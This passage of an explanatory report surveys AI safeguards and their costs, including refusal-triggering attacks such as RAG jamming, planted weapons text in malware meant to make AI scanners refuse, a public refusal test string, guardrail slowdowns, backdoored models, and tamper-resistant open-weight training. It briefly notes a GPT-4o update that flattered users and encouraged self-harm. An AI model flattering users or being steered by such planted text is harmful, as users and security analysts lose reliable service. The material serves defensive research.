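The classifier seems to have improved since then. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier development, biology and distillation as the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no figures. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, still warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the block.

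In those three categories, Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for requests that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts therefore has to pay for them. Unlike hidden degradation, this approach still tells users that a request was blocked, but legitimate users also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

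### ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025

OpenAI had faced similar complaints in September 2025. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month, paying subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages, and many objected that ChatGPT had not told them. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the company was testing a router that temporarily switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

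OpenAI wanted to give a more careful answer, and the substitute was not generally a weaker model. But subscribers who valued GPT-4o for its manner still lost what they had chosen. Telling users about the switch only when they ask is better than not telling them at all, but it mainly helps people who already suspect a switch, and someone in distress is unlikely to ask which model is replying. A prominent notice could feel like a rebuke at a bad moment, which is a reasonable objection to using one, but a small label on the reply would avoid most of that problem.

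### Altering answers to spoil copying

Researchers have also developed ways to make a model's answers less useful for distillation. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The method changes the score of every candidate:

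Score = (log-probability ÷ temperature) + λ × estimated harm to a copying model

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. To estimate the harm a token would do, the developer uses a small stand-in for the copier's model and calculates how much worse it would become at a chosen task if it trained on that token. The setting λ controls how much weight this estimate gets. The model writes normally when λ is zero and becomes more likely to choose tokens that would mislead a copier as λ increases.

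In tests on mathematics problems, models trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than models trained on ordinary samples from a teacher of equal accuracy. Raising λ eventually hurts ordinary users too, because it lowers the accuracy of the original model's own answers. The method also takes more computing power, because it needs two extra runs of the stand-in model for each token.

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains only the model's last layer, so that its answers remain useful to people but are poor training data for a model meant to copy it. Li and colleagues found that this largely preserved the original model's performance while severely reducing that of the copies. However, test scores only partly measure the effect on users. A student who reads a model's working to learn a method needs clear and correct steps, which a correct final answer does not guarantee.

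Neither method needs a trigger. If a developer applies either method to all traffic, every user receives altered answers, including the great majority who don't intend to copy the model. A developer could alter answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, but a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why, as under Fable 5's first safeguard.

### What users can establish from outside

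A single answer shows very little about whether a user has been switched to a weaker model. One user was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the new, visible safeguard moved them to Opus 4.8. The user said the work was so good that they knew about the switch only because of the notice. Asking the model what it is isn't reliable either, because a model can be wrong about its own name and a provider can tell it what to say.

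Statistical tests do better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) sent the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their best test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected about three-quarters of real differences. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed the weights to save money, for instance, or added a watermark, so a difference does not prove deception or even lower quality.

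Providers can also make detection harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests using only the text of answers work poorly when the substitute model is very similar to the original or when the provider swaps models for only some requests. Tests that use token probabilities work better, but many APIs don't provide them. A provider that recognises a test can serve the genuine model until the test ends. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid this by using queries that look like ordinary traffic.

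All three approaches would have been hard to apply to the first version of Fable 5, because they compare a service with a trusted copy of the model and Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's weights. A customer could have compared answers from one week to the next, but this would not have exposed a safeguard that was there from the first day. The safeguard also applied only to certain subjects, so in a random sample of 10,000 requests it would have weakened the answers to about three, far too few for a statistical test to detect. An auditor would have needed to ask specifically about frontier model development, and would still have had no unrestricted answers to compare with the ones they received.

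## Provoking a safeguard to cut off someone else

Most research on AI safeguards concerns people who try to get past them, but someone can also set off a safeguard on purpose to block another person. This form of spoofing causes a denial of service, in which a working service becomes unavailable to the people who rely on it. An attacker could plant content that the victim's model will read, misbehave through the victim's account or platform, or send the provider a false report. Most published experiments test planted content.

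### Early tests of deliberate false positives

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) was an early study of attacks that make safeguards block harmless requests. The researchers mainly tested Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers that detect unsafe conversations, along with chat models that refuse requests themselves. The attacker adds a short text to everything the victim sends, for example by tampering with the prompt template in the victim's software. Strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to block more than 97% of harmless requests.

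The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's access and on the target.

| What the attacker can do | Target | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the victim's prompts, with the safeguard's weights to study | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Alter the victim's prompts, after sending the safeguard test queries | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| The same | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
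| Alter the victim's prompts, reusing text made for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |
| Tamper with the model's fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| Tamper with the fine-tuning data and alter the victim's prompts | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

In every row, the attacker already has a way into the victim's software or the model's training. Someone with that much access could often do more damage by other means. Zhang and colleagues reply that blocked requests are less conspicuous than software that shuts down. The Austin case supports their point, because the dealership mistook sabotage for a mechanical fault.

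The low figures for GPT-4o are encouraging, but the reason for them is unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects a model from meaningless inserted text, yet GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage. Newer safeguards were also not always more robust, since the attack worked better on Llama Guard 3 than on the first Llama Guard. The researchers blame this on developers paying little attention to false positives that attackers provoke.

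The paper tested two kinds of defence, one that altered requests at random and one that added protective text. Both stopped some attacks, but some versions of each also removed most of the safeguard's protection, leaving it catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of safe ones.

### Jamming systems that look things up

An attacker needs much less access when a model reads material from strangers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The collection may include web pages, reviews or customer complaints, so an outsider can get text to the model by publishing it.

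In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe a version of this attack they call jamming, in which a single planted document stops the system from answering one chosen question. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Users would have little reason to suspect an attack, since models often decline to answer and there is no false statement to check.

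The researchers sampled 100 questions from each of two large datasets and tested six open-weight models. Depending on the set-up, the planted document jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. It did not affect other questions. The researchers counted any reply that failed to answer, including one that cited a lack of information, so some of these failures were not safety refusals.

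Their attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses, but must know the exact wording of the question, edit the planted document repeatedly and see how the system responds each time. Blocking one question took roughly 5,000 queries, because the search ran for 160 rounds on average and tried about 32 new versions of the document in each. A public service would have a good chance of noticing that many queries. Preparing the document on a different model avoids them but usually fails. Documents made for the six smaller models blocked only 0–13% of questions on larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers attacked three larger models directly, using just ten questions, they blocked one to three of them.

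*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works even if the attacker can't query the model or read the collection. The attacker only has to add text to the collection and know which questions to target. The added text resembles a dangerous request, so the model refuses the whole task. In the simplest version, the attacker adds one text per question, which for one dataset meant 4,232 texts in a collection of 5.2 million. With GPT-4, this blocked 79% of the targeted questions in that dataset but only about 25% in each of two others. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

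Defences that worked against one attack sometimes failed against the other. Rewording the user's question cut the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' attack to 2–16%, and retrieving more documents also helped. Against Suo and colleagues' attack, rewording made almost no difference and retrieving more documents made matters worse. This is probably because the first attack depends on text tailored to one question and one model, while the second depends on models' general tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Even without an attack, rewording made the system fail on 5–14% of questions, though it fixed a similar share that had failed before.

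Both teams could detect their own planted documents by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, perplexity averaged about 16 for ordinary documents and about 291 for planted ones. Both teams expect that an attacker could get past a perplexity filter by writing more natural text.

### Images, shared guardrails and altered models

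An attacker can also use altered images to trigger refusals. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) describes tests of four models on 161 ordinary requests, each with a picture. Changing the pixels by no more than 4 steps on a 255-step scale made every model refuse at least 88% of the requests. Finding such small changes generally requires the model's weights, so open-weight models are the more likely targets.

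A cruder method, which needs no such preparation, is to use software that adds unrelated pictures to other people's requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching such a picture is enough to change how readily some models refuse, although the direction of the change varies between models. The software could therefore worsen people's service without changing their text. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not document anyone doing it.

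An attacker can also keep a safeguard busy without causing a false positive. Some AI agents rely on a guardrail, a second model that checks what they read and do. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), researchers planted text that made the guardrail reason at great length, slowing agents by up to 148 times. When several agents shared a guardrail, one poisoned document could delay them all. The attacker only had to get the document read, which makes this more realistic than most of the image attacks. A time limit would cap the delay, but the operator would then have to choose whether to allow or block anything the guardrail hadn't finished checking.

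*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes an attacker who alters a model before the victim installs it. The altered model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, then refuses almost every time. This attack requires far more access than publishing a web page, and getting the model from a verifiable source is a good defence.

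### Malware that carries forbidden text

Criminals have already used refusal-inducing text. In June 2026, a new wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of shared code, carried passages resembling classified documents about weapons. The passages were meant to trigger refusals in the AI models that many companies use to inspect packages before installing them, and did nothing when the program ran. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that one variant infected legitimate bioinformatics tools in a public library of Python code.

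In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) reports giving one of the worm's files to several models. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every time, whether Cohen used the chatbot, the API or a coding agent. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a safeguard blocked Gemini's answer through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and recognised both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis before a separate safety layer replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model behind the same safety layer would therefore have been blocked too.

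*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with a different result. Guzmán Lorenzo put irrelevant text, including weapons-related passages, into harmless code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse it. In all seven tests, the model dismissed the text as dead code or an attempt at manipulation. But when the file contained readable functions that behaved like malware, the model refused in all three repeated runs. Together, the two experiments suggest that whether planted text works depends on the details of the file and on which safeguards surround the model. They don't show that Claude became easier to disrupt between the spring and June, because the samples are tiny and the two researchers used different files.

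The technique soon spread to espionage. In *GuardBreaker*, the security company ESET described a malicious script with a comment meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. Markovic reported the finding at the end of August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), the script was linked to a Russia-aligned group, but public reports named no AI product that it had defeated. There is good evidence that attackers are trying this, and Cohen's tests show that it can work, but it is not known how many victims missed an infection because of it.

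A refusal does the most harm when software treats the refused file as clean. Cohen recommends passing refused files to a person or to tools that don't use AI, and treating the planted text as evidence against the file. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reproduces an assessment that the trick works on naive scanners that depend on a language model, but that conventional detection rules still catch the malware. These precautions protect the company from the malware, but they don't restore the AI analysis, and someone has to do the extra work.

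Trusted access may not help much either. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) points out that verifying a security analyst does not change what is in the files the analyst examines. If a provider removes only its cyber safeguards for vetted defenders, text about biological or nuclear weapons can still trigger its other safeguards.

### A test string that anyone could plant

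Anthropic's public developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, included a string of characters that always made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. The string worked wherever Claude read it, so anyone could trigger a refusal by putting it in a web page or document that Claude would read.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, reports that someone posted it on clawtom's Wikipedia talk page, after which an AI agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page. The attacker needed nothing more than the ability to edit Wikipedia. Some people used the string to protect their own sites. aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, explains how a site owner could use it to make Claude end conversations in which it read the site's pages, though it did not work everywhere in a page and Claude often read a stored copy instead. From the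 site owner's point of view this is a way to refuse an unwanted visitor, but the person talking to Claude loses the conversation.

A page containing the string could also make Claude refuse later messages. zabuqasem's *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* explains that software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so Claude kept refusing until someone removed the string or started a new conversation. Anthropic had told developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, which stops the refusals but discards the work in that conversation.

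Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* records that the string had appeared in malware and that Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026. Before that, Olejnik advised filtering out such strings before they reached the model, and keeping tasks separate so that one refusal couldn't stop a whole batch. A filter for one fixed string is easy to build, but filtering is far less useful against ordinary language about weapons, which can be worded in many ways and may appear in legitimate documents.

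### One customer on a platform with 10,000 users

An attacker who becomes a customer of the victim's platform could trigger the safeguard with their own requests, without planting anything. Many companies build products on another company's model, and all their users' requests may reach the provider through one account. Under OpenAI's rules for its cyber models, a suspension may cover the whole organisation if the company has not given each end user an identifier.

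Suppose a company offers a security tool to 10,000 people through one of these models, and one customer deliberately sends requests that look like attacks. Without user identifiers, all 10,000 could lose the model for up to seven days. That is up to 70,000 user-days of lost access, all but seven of them for people who did nothing wrong. If each user has an identifier and OpenAI suspends only the culprit, everyone else keeps access. The attacker needs only a customer account and enough suspicious traffic to trigger a suspension. OpenAI doesn't publish its threshold, and one person's requests may not reach it on a busy platform.

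The company could also lose access without having an enemy. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing the threshold, through misuse or an ordinary classifier error, and that one user is enough to suspend everyone. Then:

Chance of at least one suspension in a year = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With identifiers, the company would instead expect about one user a year to lose access.

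OpenAI also promises warnings and human review before it suspends an individual user, but makes no such promise about suspending an organisation. A warning gives the company a chance to close a malicious customer's account, or to contact an honest customer whose password someone has stolen. A reviewer can notice that the requests don't fit the customer's usual work. Both take time, and a real attacker may keep using the model in the meantime. Review may also be harder for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, because the reviewer presumably has less to read.

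Identifiers reduce privacy because they let the provider connect everything that one person asks over weeks or months, even if the platform sends a random code instead of a name. The questions may reveal who the person is or which company's systems they are testing. A platform that serves anonymous users must either start tracking them or accept that any one of them could get everyone suspended. For most commercial products, a random code seems worth the loss of privacy, given how many people a single suspension could affect.

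### Stolen credentials and false reports

Identifiers are less helpful when the attacker uses someone else's identity. A thief with a user's password can send suspicious requests under that user's identifier, and the provider may then suspend the account, cutting off its owner for the thief's requests. If the thief has the platform's own API key, the requests appear to come from the platform, and the whole organisation is at risk again.

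This concern is based on how the suspension rules work, whereas in the malware and test string cases people actually planted content. A thief may also not want the victim suspended, because someone who steals access to a powerful model usually wants to use it, and a suspension would end that. A suspension might even help the victim by stopping the thief from running up a bill. It does harm if the provider treats the owner as the culprit or takes a week to restore access after the owner has changed the password. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary protection against phishing and software break-ins, and a manual check of the whole system when many requests suddenly fail.

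An attacker can make a false report without access to the victim's systems, because they only have to persuade the provider that a customer is misusing a model. A provider that keeps logs can compare the report with the customer's requests, so an invented report should fail if somebody checks it. A report is more dangerous if the attacker has first created evidence by misusing the model with a stolen password or as a user of the victim's platform, because the logs will then appear to support it. It is also more dangerous if the recipient has no logs, as when someone reports a jailbreak to a government that can order a supplier to withdraw a model from everyone.

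## Open-weight models built to fail when retrained for harm

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider can no longer reroute requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

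Users of an open-weight model can delete any filter that comes with it and easily undo ordinary safety training, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights and hard to train away. Researchers have tried to build models that work normally and can still learn harmless tasks, but that learn poorly or stop working altogether when someone trains them on harmful ones.

### Simulating the attack during training

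Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* with a small experiment. They wanted retraining a model for a harmful purpose to be as hard as training one from random weights. They used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The model had to still recognise people's professions but become useless for guessing their gender. Guessing gender stood in for a government's attempt to identify members of a minority.

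A simulated attacker then tried 50 combinations of settings to retrain the model on gender, and did about as well as when starting from random weights. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating retraining, did not hinder the attacker at all.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the approach to modern language models. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then repeats three steps:

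1. The developer takes the current weights and fine-tunes them on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how well the altered model handles the harmful subject, and how well the unaltered model handles ordinary text.
3. The developer slightly adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while ordinary performance stays as high as possible.

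The third step is difficult because the developer measures the damage on the altered weights but has to change the original ones. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take too much computing power. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction found at the end of the attack to the original weights.

The published objective has one part for resistance and one for ordinary use:

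min_θ  λ_TR · E_{attack ∼ A_train}[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

A loss, written *L*, is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of weights that the developer will release, and min_θ means choosing θ to make the total as small as possible.
- A_train is the collection of simulated attacks, attack is one drawn from it, and attack(θ) is the set of weights after that attack.
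- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is small when the attack has failed, and D_TR is the set of examples used to measure it.
- L_retain is small when the model still works well on ordinary text, and D_retain is a set of such text.
- λ_TR and λ_retain are numbers that set how much each part counts.

L_retain combines the model's error in predicting ordinary text with a penalty for changes in its internal activations on that text. The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a large error on the harmful subject, the simulated attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the altered model spread its predictions widely, eventually held the attacker back for the whole run.

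On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The version protected with TAR scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of retraining. Versions protected with the earlier methods tested for comparison all ended above 60%.

### From blocking a subject to breaking the model

An attacker who fails to teach a TAR model about pathogens still has a working model. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) see this as a weakness of defences that remove only selected knowledge, because a generally capable model can quickly relearn the missing material. They and others have therefore designed models that lose their general abilities when someone retrains them for harm.

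Self-Degraded Defense, described by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *SDD*, is meant to make a model less capable if someone retrains it for harm. They trained the model on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. Asked how to cyberbully a child, for example, the model might describe J. K. Rowling's career. Anyone who retrains the model for harm has to make these answers less likely, and because they are good answers, this should also damage the model's ability to write sensibly about other things. The researchers show mathematically that such damage can occur under certain conditions, but not that it always will.

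With this design, a user whose innocent question resembles a harmful one may get an irrelevant answer with no explanation. Chen and colleagues made a variant that first states that it is refusing, which avoids confusing the user, but it can still refuse innocent questions.

Like TAR, CTRAP simulates an attack and adjusts the original weights, but it measures how close the model has come to repeating a single fixed word in ordinary conversation after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The training favours weights for which a harmful step leads towards that collapse. In one example, after harmful fine-tuning, a CTRAP model began to answer a question and then wrote "error" over and over.

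*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a third method, SEAM, which trains a model so that learning from harmful examples pushes its weights in roughly the opposite direction from learning from ordinary ones. Learning a harmful skill therefore also makes the model less competent in general. Gentle retraining taught the model little that was harmful, while forceful retraining reduced its average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them.

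### What honest users lose

Some tamper-resistant models perform worse even before anyone retrains them. TAR reduced scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, even though Tamirisa and colleagues did not count the subjects they were trying to block. Scores fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biosecurity version, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry, and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity. The average loss was 10.6 percentage points, and it affected everyone who used the models, including people who never intended to retrain them.

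An outside test found a larger loss. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common set of tests for open-weight models and their defences. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, they found that the developers' published TAR model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the difference was due to formatting, because in 22% of its responses the model did not give the letter of an option as instructed. But when another AI model marked the answers by their content, the score rose only to 24%.

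Two other defences did even worse in these tests. T-Vaccine trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, and CTRL trains it on rewritten data. With default settings, both defences cut Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. These results may understate how well the methods can work. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix caused similar damage, so the data or the settings may be the cause. T-Vaccine's effect on usefulness was originally measured only after further fine-tuning, so its models may not have been intended for use straight away.

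Careful tuning reduces how much ability models lose to these defences. In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences on three models, and the loss shrank in five of the six cases. With one version of TAR, a Llama model lost 13 points on MMLU-Pro under default settings and 7 after tuning. But current safeguards often fail under continued retraining, so honest users may be accepting a less capable model for protection that a persistent attacker can remove.

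The collapse-based methods appear much cheaper for honest users, at least in their designers' own tests. The table gives scores as percentages.

| Method and model | Test | Undefended | Defended | Defended, after harmless fine-tuning | Defended, after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| SDD, Llama-2-7B | OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 13.4 |
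| SDD, Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 46.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| SDD, Llama-2-7B-chat | OpenBookQA | 33.4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 13.8 |
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | Average of four general tests | 51.6 | 50.8 | 52.4 | Below 30 |

Llama-2-7B had never been trained to follow instructions, so the improvement in the first row probably came from its first examples of well-written answers. It does not mean that SDD makes models more capable. The chat version is a fairer comparison because it had already been trained to follow instructions, and SDD changed it little until the harmful fine-tuning.

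Developers who fine-tune a model mostly care about the task they are teaching it. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models to judge film reviews, sort news stories and solve school mathematics problems. Averaged over the three models, CTRAP raised accuracy on the reviews from 93.0% to 93.7%, lowered it on the news from 85.6% to 84.9%, and left it at 40.7% on mathematics, though Qwen2-7B lost 3 points there and Gemma 2 gained about 3. SEAM also did slightly better than the undefended model on some tasks and slightly worse on others. On mathematics it scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model.

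Film reviews are an easy test because they are very unlike harmful material. Wang and colleagues tried a harder one, fine-tuning SEAM on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. Its general score rose slightly, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. This is encouraging for someone building a medical advice service, for example. A content-moderation team may need to train a model on harmful exchanges so that it can recognise them, and that data would look much more like an attacker's, so the result is less informative about their case.

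A rough comparison shows why degrading a model for everyone can do more harm than an occasional false alarm. The original model scored 42.3 points above guessing on MMLU, and TAR's biosecurity version lost 12.6 of those points, or about 30%. If those points fairly measure usefulness, a trap that does no harm until it triggers would have to ruin three in ten honest users' copies to do as much damage. Nothing in the tests on harmless data suggests a failure rate near that. But the tests used only a handful of datasets and small models of up to 9 billion parameters, and developers can't infer much about their own projects from an average.

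### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched each document for terms linked to biological threats. If a document contained two or more, they sent it to a classifier or, in the stricter version, removed it. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data.

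The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They performed no worse on unrelated subjects, and harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but a developer has to do it before training begins.

Filtering has no trigger, so it is not use-conditioned disabling. The model lacks the knowledge no matter who uses it or what they do. An attacker therefore can't trigger the safeguard against a particular victim, and neither can an honest developer trigger it by accident. A buyer can also test what the model knows before relying on it, whereas testing for a hidden trigger would mean trying many kinds of retraining.

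A drawback of filtering is that every specialist in the filtered subject loses the knowledge. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their stricter filter discarded 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. They found no loss in subjects outside biology or in school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because these overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. Their test of dangerous knowledge includes a question about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher also needs to know. Such a researcher would find the model just as hard to retrain as an attacker would.

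A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. The models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An honest virologist can therefore partly make up for the filtering by supplying the relevant papers, but an attacker can do the same. Filtering is also poorly suited to some subjects. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can filter out knowledge of offensive hacking without losing what defenders need.

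### Could someone turn a trap on an honest developer?

Whether the model fails depends on how training changes its weights, not on why someone is training it. An honest developer could therefore trigger the failure by mistake if their data contained enough harmful material, and someone else might add such material on purpose.

Two of the teams have tested mixtures of harmless and harmful data, although they were studying attackers who hide harmful examples, not saboteurs. Yi and colleagues found that mixed data activated CTRAP's trap, but more gradually than purely harmful data did. Wang and colleagues found that retraining on data that was 20% harmful barely changed SEAM's general score, which went from 50.9% to 50.8%. This is good evidence that moderate contamination doesn't automatically destroy a model, but the result may not hold for other ways of training. The retraining in that test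 appears to have been fairly mild, and in another experiment at a similar intensity, even purely harmful data lowered SEAM's score only to 47.7%.

The same experiment shows that the safeguard can help a developer whose data someone has contaminated. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 76.6, while SEAM's rose only from 3.8 to 9.5. Without SEAM, the developer would have ended up with a model that readily answered dangerous requests. Hossain and colleagues confirmed that even entirely harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so an honest developer may have more to fear from losing a safeguard than from triggering one.

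Collapse also seems too unreliable to make a good weapon. Hossain and colleagues trained SDD into newer models and then retrained them for harm, counting only runs that kept at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. On two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the results were close to those for undefended versions, so harmful retraining had succeeded without the intended collapse. But the researchers had tried 40 combinations of settings to find the most effective ones, and a developer who doesn't know that the data is contaminated has no reason to do this. Collapse might therefore affect a careless honest developer but not a patient attacker, though this is an inference and not a finding.

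The risk from a modified copy also rests on inference. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many people who alter and redistribute them, any of whom could introduce harmful behaviour. The experiment described earlier, in which an altered model refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared, shows that a model can in principle be sabotaged before it is installed. A modified copy might similarly contain a trap that its original publisher never put there. However, somebody who can alter the weights has simpler ways to harm users, so collapse-based defences may add little to this danger. They could still bring suspicion on a developer whose model collapsed, who might have to explain that they had not been retraining it for harm.

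This method could block legitimate uses even without contaminated data or an intruder. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the model's creator decides which tasks count as harmful, and that this decision can reflect the creator's biases. The task in their experiment, inferring gender from biographies, has legitimate uses, since a researcher might need it to check a hiring system for discrimination. A company could use the same method to block tasks that were merely bad for business. Anthropic's first safeguard on frontier-development requests raised the same worry about a hosted model. Anthropic could remove that safeguard within two days, but a publisher can't remove a built-in restriction from copies that people have already downloaded.

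Henderson and colleagues reply that licences for open models often forbid certain uses already, and that blocking a task merely builds such a rule into the model. But users can read a licence, argue about what it means or ask for an exception, whereas they can't tell which tasks a publisher has blocked by looking at the model's weights. Publishers who use these methods should at least state what they trained the model to resist and report how it performs on legitimate work in the same field.

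### Starting again from an intact copy

A developer whose model collapses has no operator to appeal to. Nobody reviewed the retraining or decided to stop it, and the publisher may never learn that it happened. Repair is also impractical, since Wang and colleagues found a collapsed SEAM model extremely hard to restore.

The developer can reload the original weights. Fine-tuning changes only the copy in use, so an untouched file still works, and the developer needs no permission to run it. Nobody can disable that file remotely, which is an important advantage over a chip that depends on someone renewing its licence. The loss is then limited to the failed training run and the time it takes to find the cause. This could still be expensive for a large project, particularly because training also fails for ordinary reasons and the developer may repeat the run several times before suspecting the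 safeguard. Fine-tuning an undefended model on the same data would help show whether the safeguard was responsible.

Reloading the model does not remove contamination from the training data, so the developer has to check the data before trying again. If the downloaded copy was altered, the developer needs a fresh one from the original publisher, ideally with a cryptographic signature to confirm it is unchanged. If the publisher deliberately blocked something the developer legitimately needs, every intact copy will have the same restriction.

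## AI chips that stop working without a valid licence

A developer with an intact copy of an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Several researchers have proposed that advanced AI chips should require a digital licence, a small signed file that specifies how much work a chip may do. If the licence runs out and nobody renews it, the chip slows down or stops. This licence is different from an export licence, which is a government's permission to send the chip abroad.

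Supporters of chip licensing mainly want to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. With licensing, the chips would have stopped working in China unless the smuggler kept renewing their licences under false pretences.

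Chip licensing is still a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classed off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but with no working prototype. Chips already on sale contain several of the necessary parts, though.

### How a chip would use up its licence

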